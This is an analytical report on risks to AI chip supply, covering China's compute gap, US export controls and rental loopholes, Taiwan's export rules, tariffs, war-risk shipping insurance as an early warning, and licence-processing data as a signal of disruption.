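High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest constraint. The United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024, and Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, because Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes.

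Multiplying the two figures shows that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei could smuggle in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei is the only Chinese company in these forecasts. Other Chinese firms also make accelerators, but none is large enough to narrow the gap much.

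Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of electricity for bigger sites, so the shortage is in chips, although Huawei's chips also do less work per unit of energy.

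Peak speed somewhat understates the disadvantage of using Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts them into "H100-equivalents" using peak operations per second, a standard method that leaves out software and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers in China will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

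### What the shortage did to Chinese developers

DeepSeek's experience in 2025 is the clearest public example of a training delay. In August, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that it had run into persistent technical problems when it tried. It went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept Huawei chips for inference, and missed a launch planned for May. The account relied on unnamed sources, and other problems may have added to the delay.

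For most developers, the shortage seems to have meant fewer experiments. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American labs could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that other Chinese technology leaders were also lowering expectations at about the same time.

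Inference has been easier to move to Chinese chips because developers can split it into many small jobs instead of running tens of thousands of chips together for weeks. DeepSeek now serves a substantial share of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code it uses for this.

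That code may matter more than the traffic, because developers have spent years tuning their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and every company that switched to Huawei had to redo much of that work. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that DeepSeek wants to help other teams switch. The article appeared in Chinese state media and mostly covers the jump in related share prices, which reflect investors' hopes and are weak evidence of how well the chips perform.

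It is harder to tell how much training has moved to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says this claim still needs technical scrutiny. Technopolis News, by contrast, reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, though it doesn't explain what those signs are. Both accounts could be right if developers use Nvidia chips for their best models and Chinese ones for others.

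### Renting abroad and smuggling

A Chinese company could legally use banned chips as long as the chips stayed in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data centre contractor Introl, reports that the Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and that Tencent arranged a $1.2 billion deal.

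American lawmakers had tried to stop this. One bill stalled in the Senate, and the House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the House vote and the rule sent mixed signals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that industry groups and foreign governments opposed the bill.

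BIS issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any country if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide Chinese companies with a total TPP of more than 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings.

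The limit works out to about 760 H200s or just over 200 B300s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the limit. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of GPUs used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000. If those were Nvidia's A100s, as is widely believed, the new limit is about a tenth of that cluster's computing power. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to run a small service or adapt an existing model, but probably not to train a leading one.

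BIS can refuse new chips to an operator in Malaysia, but it can't switch off the ones already running there. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on operators that want to expand, but one that already has all the chips it needs could ignore it, at least for a while.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Even at the pace of its best quarter, the H200 trade would have been worth less than $10 billion a year. The Jefferies figure includes lost sales to non-Chinese customers, but the gap suggests that rented compute had become much more important to Chinese developers than licensed imports.

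Estimates of smuggling vary too widely to add to these figures confidently. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate for the year, 140,000, is well above the roughly 90,000 chips that Nvidia sold under licence in its best quarter for the H200. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. Smuggled chips usually cost more and come without the maker's support.

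### Did the controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

The argument that export controls slowed Chinese AI depends on the size of the chip shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output. It also calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than its own factories could produce before 2028 or 2029. Sellers expected demand on that scale, since the licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, although some applications may have overlapped.

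Critics reply that controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. A developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to spend months adapting its software to Huawei's. DeepSeek did that work, and other companies can now use the result even if Nvidia returns. Epoch AI's production estimates contradict a Huawei executive's claim, quoted by Geopolitechs, that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. The executive also had an obvious interest in making that claim.

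Another objection is that export controls hurt American companies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* warns that controls will cripple American makers of chip manufacturing equipment by taking away Chinese sales, and cites New York Federal Reserve research that found significant costs for the companies the rules were meant to protect. Nvidia's accounts support this argument less, since the company found other buyers for nearly everything it made. Equipment makers depend more on China and may not replace lost sales as easily.

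The controls probably did both things, on different timescales. They increased demand for Chinese chips quickly, but output has grown slowly because Huawei also lacks foreign memory and the best manufacturing machines. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of the progress would have happened anyway. Since August 2025, part of the shortage has also been Beijing's own choice. A comparison of Chinese and American compute in 2026 therefore can't isolate the effect of American policy.

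### Could US partners lose access too?

The November rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips require an export licence, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security fears that buyers there will pass chips on to China. American companies can still supply their own data centres in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipments, so local operators and their customers are likely to face licensing delays first.

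The Gulf states are in the same position. In practice, BIS stopped enforcing their licence requirement while it reconsidered a global rule from January 2025, but it has now resumed enforcement. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists the affected countries, including Bahrain. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced huge data centre projects with American support. The US government did not authorise the first large purchases by their national AI companies, G42 and Humain, until November, when it allowed each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

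Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Germany can still buy accelerators without this kind of licence. But friendly relations with the United States don't guarantee access. The January 2025 rule, which BIS has now formally withdrawn, would have limited purchases by Poland, Switzerland and more than 100 other countries. Export restrictions can also apply to finished AI systems. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. A developer or business that rents an American model could therefore lose access to it even if its chip supply is unaffected.

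A government can quickly make open-ended export permission temporary. In 2025, the United States withdrew the open-ended approvals that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their Chinese factories, then gave them approvals for 2026 only. Those factories make ordinary memory, so the change had little effect on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Taiwan's own export rules

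Taiwan licenses exports of strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to the list of buyers for which exporters need approval. This addressed a gap that had let Huawei obtain large numbers of processors from TSMC through an intermediary. TSMC had already stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders.

American rules now also affect which designers TSMC can serve. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip unless the designer has US approval or the chip meets certain tests. Morrison Foerster says the November rule removed some ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. A start-up without approval could therefore design a chip and pay for the wafers but have trouble getting them.

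Taiwan has made only one notable attempt to use chip exports in a diplomatic dispute. In September 2025, after South Africa tried to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria, Taipei announced that 47 kinds of goods, including chips, would need approval for export to South Africa. It suspended the plan within days, before the restrictions took effect. Taiwan could in principle do far more damage to a large buyer, but its largest AI customers are American. It has little reason to cut them off because it relies on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support.

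### Do tariffs interrupt supply?

Tariffs make chips more expensive, which usually affects who buys them before it affects how many are made. The 25% tariff of January 2026 covers a narrow group of advanced chips and exempts those for American data centres. In practice, it has mainly been a way to collect the government's share of sales to China.

Removing the tariff exemption would hurt American developers directly. If prices rose 25%, a developer with a fixed budget would get 20% fewer accelerators. TSMC would still make the remaining accelerators, and buyers in countries without the tariff could take them. American companies might also install more chips in their foreign data centres.

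The US government has threatened wider tariffs to bring production to the United States. Under a January 2026 agreement with Taiwan, a company building American chip factories can import up to two and a half times their planned capacity without paying these tariffs while it builds them, and one and a half times once they are finished. TSMC qualifies because of its plants in Arizona. Smaller Taiwanese suppliers without American factories have less protection, and a tariff on their circuit boards or power parts would raise the cost of every server that uses them.

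## How early does shipping insurance warn of a disruption?

Insurers raise their prices within about two days of the first attacks on a sea route, but they rarely do so beforehand. Rates for the Gulf were flat or falling in the week before the 2026 war. The clearest recent warning came from the Black Sea, where London insurers declared the waters around Ukraine high-risk nine days before Russia invaded in February 2022.

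A late signal can still be useful to AI developers. If every gas tanker stayed away from Taiwan, a jump in war-risk premiums on the second day would come about nine days before the island's 11-day stock of gas ran out. As of early December 2026, no published report shows a rise in these premiums since China's coast guard patrols began in June, and Taiwan is not on the London market's list of high-risk areas.

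### How war-risk insurance works

Shipowners buy hull and machinery insurance, which pays for accidental damage to the ship. They also buy protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance, most of them from mutual associations called clubs, to cover their liabilities to others, such as claims for crew injuries or coastal pollution. The owner of the goods buys cargo insurance separately. Ordinary policies exclude war, so shipowners also buy war-risk insurance against attack, terrorism and seizure.

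A shipowner typically pays hundreds of thousands of dollars for an annual war policy, according to Lloyd's List's *US, UK and Israeli ships charged three times more than others*. The policy covers most of the world, but the insurer can charge an additional premium for a trip into a listed area. The broker George Grishin explains in Argus' *Q&A* (2026) that listing an area automatically removes war cover for calls there. The owner then has to buy it back, usually for seven days at a time, at a percentage of the ship's value.

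The Joint War Committee, a group of senior London underwriters (the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price), draws up the list with advice from a security firm. The committee itself doesn't set prices. The Lloyd's Market Association, the trade body that publishes the list, says brokers and insurers negotiate each rate individually.

Insurers change their terms during the year by sending a notice of cancellation, but this doesn't necessarily end the cover. The Swedish Club's *War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026), dated 3 March, cancelled the club's existing terms from 13 March and reinstated the cover at the same moment with five more countries on the list. The usual notice period for a change to the list is seven days, but HKSOA, the Hong Kong shipowners' association, told its members that the committee's March changes would take effect after only 72 hours.

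These short notice periods help explain why prices give so little warning. An insurer that can change its terms within a week does not need to charge in February for a war that might begin in March. In *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026), Dorothea Ioannou, head of the American P&I Club, says underwriters keep premiums fairly low in peacetime and reserve the right to raise them once a conflict starts.

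### What an owner pays at 0.25% and at 5%

For a ship worth $100 million, seven days of cover in a listed area costs $250,000 at a rate of 0.25% and $5 million at 5%. The final bill can be lower, because insurers often refund part of the premium if the owner makes no claim. In April 2026, these refunds were 35% to 50% for ships staying inside the Gulf. A published quote can therefore be nearly twice what the owner ends up paying.

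Whether the owner can afford the higher rate depends on the cargo. At 10%, the owner of a $140 million supertanker would pay $14 million, or about $7 for each of its two million barrels of oil. A Lloyd's List editor estimated a close figure of $7 or $8 a barrel in *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz* (LaRocco, 2026).

Gas tankers are the ships that matter most for Taiwan. If each were worth $200 million, a 5% premium would add $10 million to a delivery. Taiwan needs about 75 deliveries a quarter, so the extra cost would be roughly $750 million, or less than 2% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Taiwan could pay that, so a premium of this size would be a serious problem mainly if it meant owners and crews were no longer willing to sail there.

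### Hormuz premiums rose after the attacks

Lloyd's List found that most quotes for the region were between 0.15% and 0.25% of a ship's value in the week before the war began on 28 February 2026. Quotes seemed to have fallen recently because insurers had spare capacity and were competing for business.

Saul and Jones (2026) reported in *Mideast Gulf ship insurance costs soar as US-Iran war escalates, say sources* that by Monday 2 March the rate for the rest of the Gulf had reached 1% and most underwriters were not offering cover through the Strait of Hormuz. Those that did quoted 1.5% to 3%.

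| Date in 2026 | Quotes for Hormuz, as a share of ship value | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | 0.15–0.25% | No attacks yet |
| 2–3 March | 1.5–3%, with many insurers not quoting | War began; Iran hit tankers |
| 25 March | 4–10%, with quotes sometimes withdrawn | Attacks on shipping |
| Early June | 4.5–10% | Strait still mostly closed |
| Late June | 2–4% | Preliminary US-Iran deal |
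| 10 July | About 5% | Attacks on three tankers |
| 22 July | 7.5–10% | Eight ships hit in eight days |
| 25 September | 6–9% | Fighting also in the Red Sea |

The late March range comes from Caixin's *Hormuz Insurance Crunch Sends Shipping Costs Soaring* (2026). The June figures combine estimates from brokers and tanker companies in Lin's *IMO chief urges governments to curb high insurance rates, prompts insurers' backlash* (2026) with a lower one from Xinhua's *War-risk insurance rates for Strait of Hormuz vessels rise amid renewed tensions* (2026), which is also the source for 10 July. S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026) gives the broker Marsh's figure for late July. The latest range comes from Saul's *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (2026). Rates probably stayed high into the autumn, since *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters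 another total loss as attacks surge* (Sellers, 2026) reports that attacks were increasing again in mid-October.

Premiums also lagged behind events in July. They had fallen by more than half from their peak before Iran attacked three tankers on 6 and 7 July, and they rose again only after the attacks. Anyone relying on them at the start of the month would have concluded that the strait was getting safer.

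The figures are also imprecise. One underwriter quoted by i-law put the going rate at 8% to 10% a week, while an insurer known for low prices was still offering 1.5% to 3%. The higher figure may have been "go-away pricing", a quote so high that the customer will look elsewhere. According to another i-law article, few owners were buying at 7.5% to 10%. A change from 0.25% to 3% is large enough to stand out despite this variation, but a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% might only reflect a reporter's choice of broker.

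### When insurers moved first

The committee added Black Sea waters to its list on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia invaded, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Insurance Weapon* (2026). A London broker recalls in World Finance's *The business of insuring conflict* that war rates, long at zero, jumped to 3% and briefly 5% very soon after the invasion. Lloyd's List also mentions unconfirmed claims of 10%.

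The committee's listing added little for anyone who followed the news, because the American government had been saying publicly for weeks that Russia might invade Ukraine. Without those statements, nine days' warning would have been useful.

Premiums rose only slightly before the attacks in the Red Sea in July 2026. On 20 July, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, declared an embargo on Saudi shipping. Two days later, the rate for the Bab el-Mandeb strait had risen from 0.3% to 0.5%. Marsh's head of marine insurance was still waiting to see whether the group would carry out its threat. Within days, the Houthis attacked two ships. The committee extended the listed area on 29 July, and by late September ships with Saudi links were paying about 3% to call at the port of Yanbu.

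The list has also produced false alarms. The committee added Guyana in December 2023, when neighbouring Venezuela was pressing a claim to much of its territory. No war has followed, but calls to Guyana's offshore oil installations are still on the list. In August 2005, the committee kept the Strait of Malacca listed over shipowners' objections (Insurance Journal, *Strait of Malacca to Retain 'War Risk' Zone Designation*, 2005), and there was no war there either.

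Premiums for Hormuz had risen 60% above their 2024 level by mid-2025, which Small Wars Journal takes as evidence that the market also anticipated the conflict there. But the rise came more than eight months before the war, around the time of an earlier, brief round of fighting with Iran, and rates were low again by February. The journal recommends that military headquarters monitor premiums and says the quotes are public, but Lloyd's List says insurers treat them as confidential. The list of areas is public, so outsiders can follow it much more reliably than prices.

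### Did insurers close the Strait of Hormuz?

Several analysts say that insurers closed the Strait of Hormuz. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that they did so before Iran's navy could, because ports, banks and charterers all require ships to have cover. In its account, insurers didn't have to refuse anyone, because charging more than any owner would pay had the same effect. Some liability cover that had cost $25,000 a year rose to around $30,000 a week. *The Insurance Trigger*, by Tang, makes a similar argument and applies it to Taiwan. Tang writes that traffic fell from 138 transits to fewer than eight within days of insurers withdrawing cover, and that "no ships were seized nor missiles were fired".

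Tang's description of events is wrong. By 2 March, the fighting had damaged at least three tankers and killed a seafarer, and at least 150 ships had dropped anchor, according to MarineLink's *Commercial Vessel Risk Rises Sharply, Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover* (2026). Iran said the same day that it would fire on any ship trying to pass. The Joint War Committee counts more than 45 attacks on merchant ships on its Lloyd's Market Association page, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, had counted more than 72 by early September.

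The notices of cancellation came too late to have stopped those ships. gCaptain's *Ship War Risk Insurance Canceled After Iran Strikes* reported that five P&I clubs dated them 1 March, to take effect on 5 March. The notices mainly affected cover for the liabilities of companies that charter ships, a narrower kind of insurance than many readers assumed. The Lloyd's Market Association says that hull war cover remained available throughout, and that many masters stayed at anchor because they feared for their ships and crews.

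London insurers have an interest in saying that their market worked, but shipowners gave much the same explanation. S&P Global's *Tankers take insurance at record premiums; yet stay away from Hormuz* (2026) found that at least four tanker companies had bought war cover at the new rates by 9 March, but most still kept their ships out of the strait, citing danger to their crews. Only four ships crossed on 8 March, compared with about 135 a day in February. If insurance had been the main obstacle, these companies should have been among the first to sail.

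Insurance did make matters worse for some ships. When an underwriter declines to quote, as most did on 2 March, a mortgaged ship usually cannot sail even if its crew is willing. In June, the shipbroker BRS found that premiums deterred owners of tankers carrying refined fuels more than owners of crude carriers, because freight rates for refined fuels had risen less (S&P Global's *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers* (2026)). On 8 July, some war insurers were advising owners to pause their voyages, according to Claims Journal's *Sources* (2026).

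Iran's attacks and threats therefore closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the cost of insurance probably slowed its reopening. This evidence shows only what insurers and crews do when someone is firing at ships. Tang's argument implies that China could empty Taiwanese ports with an inspection rule and the paperwork that follows it, which the Hormuz evidence doesn't support.

### What insurers have done about Taiwan

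Insurers became more cautious about Taiwan after their losses in Ukraine. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Leads Insurers in Raising Rates, Cutting Taiwan Cover* (2023) reported that Lloyd's underwriters were charging more and offering less cover for risks involving the island. Some restrictions dated from the third quarter of 2022, when China held large military exercises nearby. The restrictions began in political risk insurance, which covers losses such as confiscated assets, and were spreading to insurance for ships. One American insurer was introducing exclusions for voyages to Taiwanese waters.

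Lloyd's had also asked its members in January 2023 how much they stood to lose in several scenarios, the mildest of which was a Chinese naval quarantine. If enough members had large exposures, Lloyd's could tell them to reduce their business or hold more capital. Premiums and limits can therefore change because an insurer has too many policies in one place, even when the danger hasn't changed. More than three years later, none of those scenarios has happened, so the 2023 restrictions were better evidence of insurers' caution than of China's plans.

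The Joint War Committee has not added Taiwan to its list of high-risk areas since the patrols began. Its first revision after that, *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) of 29 July, extended the Red Sea area, amended the entries for Saudi Arabia and Eritrea, and removed Pakistan. The current version, JWLA-035 of 16 September, includes neither Taiwan nor any other East Asian waters (full text in TT Club, *Listed Area*, 2026).

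Private quotes might have risen without anyone reporting it. Taiwan isn't listed, so ships going there don't routinely pay an additional premium, and there may be no regular price to watch. Yeh (2026) reports in *Maritime issues need framework for a crisis* that at a conference in Taiwan in October, a South Korean researcher described higher insurance costs as a future effect of Chinese inspections. Commodity ships were still using the patrolled waters when the patrols began. They made 527 transits east of Taiwan in June, compared with 420 through the Taiwan Strait, according to MarineTraffic figures that gCaptain published.

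### Would a customs quarantine raise premiums?

A quarantine could begin before insurers formally changed anything. In the CSIS scenario, China's customs rule takes effect 48 hours after the announcement, whereas even the committee's hurried changes in March 2026 took 72 hours. Individual underwriters could immediately quote higher prices for new policies, but in the first days annual policies would still cover many ships heading for Taiwan.

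The committee could list Taiwan without waiting for violence. It already lists Venezuela, where it currently considers seizure or detention a greater concern than attack. Ships would face a similar danger in a quarantine.

Premiums might still understate that danger, because war policies often don't cover it. Standard London clauses exclude the detention of a ship for breaking customs or trading regulations. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court applied this exclusion to the *B Atlantic*, which Venezuela had detained after smugglers strapped cocaine to its hull, and the insurers didn't have to pay. If China seized a ship for not filing a declaration, the insurer could make the same argument. The owner might reply that Chinese customs law doesn't apply in Taiwanese waters, but few owners would want to risk a $200 million ship on winning that point in court. They could file the declaration or stay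 away instead, and premiums might hardly change because insurers weren't carrying the risk.

Cover against being trapped in port would add little to premiums in a short quarantine, because owners can usually claim for a total loss only after the ship has been stuck for six or 12 months, and the full CSIS scenario lasts just over two weeks. Standard hull war policies also end automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. A London insurer quoting for a voyage to Taiwan therefore doesn't have to price in the worst outcome, an American war with China.

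Price differences between ships may give a better warning than the average price. In early March, ships with American, British or Israeli links paid three times as much as others for cover in the Middle East. In September, ships without Saudi links were paying 0.2% to 0.3% in the Red Sea, about a tenth of the rate for Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu. In the CSIS scenario, China first targets Taiwanese-owned ships. If insurers began charging Taiwanese owners much more than Chinese ones for the same voyage, that would suggest insurers expected selective enforcement, even if the average price had barely moved.

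### Why ship premiums can miss chips sent by air

Finished accelerators leave Taiwan by plane. Aircraft and ships have separate war insurance, so their premiums can diverge. A broker told World Finance that after the spring ceasefire in the Gulf, aviation insurers dropped nearly all their extra charges for flights to the wider Middle East, keeping some only for Tel Aviv and Lebanon. War insurance for ships passing through Hormuz still cost many times the pre-war rate.

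Aviation policies typically let the insurer cancel or revise war cover at seven days' notice. If several insurers gave notice for Taiwan at once, that would signal danger to chip exports more directly than any ship insurance premium. Airlines might cancel flights first, so the notices could come too late to be a warning.

Another sign would be a cut in cover for aircraft confiscation. Some insurers were already reducing this cover for Taiwan in 2023, after roughly 400 leased planes were stranded in Russia, with estimated losses of more than $10 billion. The English High Court later ruled that the owners had lost those planes on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that war-risk insurers had to pay. The ruling shows that a government order alone can cause an enormous aviation claim, so pressure short of war could cause one too.

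Cargo insurance would reflect the risk to the chips themselves, but its war cover usually applies only while goods are aboard a ship or aircraft, so it wouldn't protect accelerators waiting in a warehouse near Taipei's airport. A higher rate would do little to deter buyers, since an extra 1% on an H200 costing $27,000 is $270. Insurers would probably show their concern by limiting the value they cover on one flight. These limits are rarely public, but chip companies and their freight forwarders would hear about them quickly.

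### How government backing could mute the signal

Governments can keep insurance available in a crisis by promising to pay some of the losses. They usually do this through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Within days of the war starting, the American government offered to reinsure Gulf shipping. By the end of March, its development finance agency had a $20 billion plan with the insurer Chubb, and the plan later grew to $40 billion.

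Shipowners made little use of the scheme at first. The marine head of the broker Gallagher told World Finance that it still wasn't operating in early May and that there was no real need for it, because cover had always been available. This fits the evidence that danger was the main obstacle in the strait, but the low use may also reflect the fact that the scheme wasn't running.

A backstop seems to work better once the danger is limited enough for crews to accept it. In the Black Sea, a scheme backed by the British and Ukrainian governments provided up to $50 million of hull cover and the same amount of liability cover for ships using a corridor along the western coast. World Finance estimates that Ukrainian exports have since recovered to about 90% of their pre-war level, although that includes goods sent by road and river. Tang proposes that the United States negotiate similar cover for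 Taiwan in advance, so that a Chinese announcement doesn't scare insurers away. Such a scheme might work better in a coast guard quarantine than in Hormuz, because shipowners would mainly fear losing money and time.

A subsidised premium is less useful as a warning because it no longer reflects the whole risk. Suppose insurers think a $100 million ship has a 5% chance of being lost on a voyage. Ignoring their costs and profit, they need to charge $5 million. If a government agrees to pay 80% of any loss without charge, they need to charge only $1 million, so the quoted rate falls from 5% to 1% even though the ship is in as much danger as before. The rate would fall much less if the government charged a commercial price for its share.

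Governments can also pressure insurers directly. On 8 July 2026, the head of the IMO urged governments to push for lower premiums at Hormuz, arguing that rates still reflected the peak of the crisis. Iran had attacked three tankers there in the previous two days, and the IMO advised ships that same day to avoid the strait. The insurers' international association replied that prices reflected risk, and within two weeks the rate had doubled.

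## What do licence records, delivery times and prices reveal?

Public trade records tend to confirm an interruption at about the time it begins to affect factories. On 4 April 2025, China began requiring licences to export some rare-earth magnets. Customs figures published 46 days later showed that magnet shipments had halved, and within another week Suzuki had stopped building its Swift car for lack of parts. Prices and delivery times can rise sooner, but they also rise when demand grows. In 2026, memory chips became scarce and expensive because AI data centres were buying so many of them, although no government had cut off the supply.

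The records are most useful when they separate trade by country and by buyer, because a politically motivated cut in supply usually affects a few countries or buyers much more than the rest. A surge in demand makes nearly everyone wait longer or pay more.

### Why the average US licence time can hide a freeze

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its processing times for export licences once a year, and late. BIS had not yet published its report for 2024 or 2025 when Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) described the agency's backlog. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 mentions an indictment from March 2026, so its figures for January 2025 came out more than a year after that month.

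BIS took an average of 62 days to process about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, compared with 60 days the year before. It calls this expeditious because the law allows 90 days. But the average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, when it handled nearly 38,000 applications. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, unrelated to export policy, slowed reviews and lengthened that year's average.

The average also covers only applications that BIS has finished. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, decides 80 of them in 40 days each and sets the other 20 aside. The reported average is 40 days because it leaves out the 20 on hold. If BIS then decides those 20 after 400 days each, the average for all 100 rises to 112 days, but only as the freeze ends.

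The same annual report describes a far bigger change that the average processing time doesn't reflect. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, which names foreign buyers under special restrictions. Most were for Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16 such licences. Assuming the earlier licences were spread evenly over four years, the rate fell by about 96%, in a year when the average processing time rose by two days. BIS has a political reason to stress the contrast, and some companies may have stopped applying.

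Surveys of exporters are quicker and include pending applications. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 technology companies in early 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half reported average review times of over 180 days. In July, the US-China Business Council, a trade group, also surveyed 31 companies. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) found that 66% had licences pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years.

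These numbers probably overstate the typical wait. Both samples are small, the companies want faster licences, and those with the worst experiences had the most reason to reply. In the CSIS survey, companies that sell mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, but these medians come from only 20 and 7 companies respectively. Applications for China may also raise harder security questions.

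Several companies told CSIS that licence applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage, waiting for instructions from the agency's leaders. A staff shortage would be more likely to delay applications at every stage and for every destination. Some delays fit that pattern too, since chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell to allies such as Japan and Britain.

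A bill introduced in April 2026 would require BIS to report licence numbers and processing times every quarter, according to congress.wiki (2026). A count of pending applications by destination would be the most useful addition for early warning.

### What share of Chinese licences gets approved?

China's commerce ministry doesn't publish approval rates. In June 2025, it said only that it had approved "a certain number" of rare-earth applications. Outsiders rely on European business groups that count their members' applications, and the groups' results vary widely.

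In early June 2025, the car-parts association CLEPA estimated in *Urgent action needed* that China had approved about a quarter of its members' export licence applications. A few weeks later, CLEPA's *Progress in export license processing* put the share at 50% to 60%. In September, however, the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China counted only 19 approvals out of 141 applications, or 13%, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). By November, China had approved just over half of about 2,000 applications, the EU's trade commissioner said in Kitco's *EU, China created special channel to ensure rare earth supplies, commissioner says* (2025).

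China probably didn't tighten its controls in September and then loosen them again. In Fortune's *European firms still can’t easily get Chinese rare earths, says business lobby* (2025), the chamber's president described the 141 as applications it had raised with its members, and companies are more likely to ask a lobby group for help when an application is stuck. Magnet exports had also recovered by then. An approval rate can also fall without any tightening of controls. If a ministry has approved 60 of 100 applications and then receives another 100, its approval rate drops from 60% to 30% until it processes the new ones.

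Knowing whose applications are slow helps more. Amann and Chen of Reuters reported in late June 2025 that approvals took longer, or had lower priority, when the final user was in the United States or the goods passed through a third country such as India. That points to a political motive. But CLEPA found that procedures differed between Chinese provinces, which looks more like local officials struggling with a new rule.

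A regional approval rate can also hide a ban on particular companies. S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026) reported that on 24 July 2026 China barred exporters from supplying dual-use goods to 14 European organisations without special authorisation. Fourteen refusals would barely change a rate based on 2,000 applications, even though supply to those 14 buyers has stopped.

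CLEPA found that extra customs checks could add one or two weeks after approval. *China Export Controls Concerning* (Porylo) describes a survey in which 40% of the chamber's respondents said the approval process took longer than the official 45 days. The same share said export controls had added more than two months to deliveries. In April 2026, the European Chamber (2026) still described the process as taking up to several months.

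European figures are also a poor guide to how China treats other countries. China agreed in October 2026 to keep a fast track for European rare-earth licences, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026), but a Japanese or Taiwanese chipmaker can't assume the same treatment.

### How long did the magnet rule take to stop factories?

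Chinese customs usually publishes headline trade totals for the previous month between the 7th and the 10th, and the breakdown by product and country on about the 20th. On this schedule, the most informative figures in 2025 came out around the time of the first factory stoppages, or later.

| Days after the rule | Date in 2025 | What happened or came out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 April | China requires licences |
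| 46 | 20 May | Detailed figures: magnet exports halved in April |
| 52 | 26 May | Suzuki stops making the Swift |
| About 60 | Early June | Several European parts plants stop |
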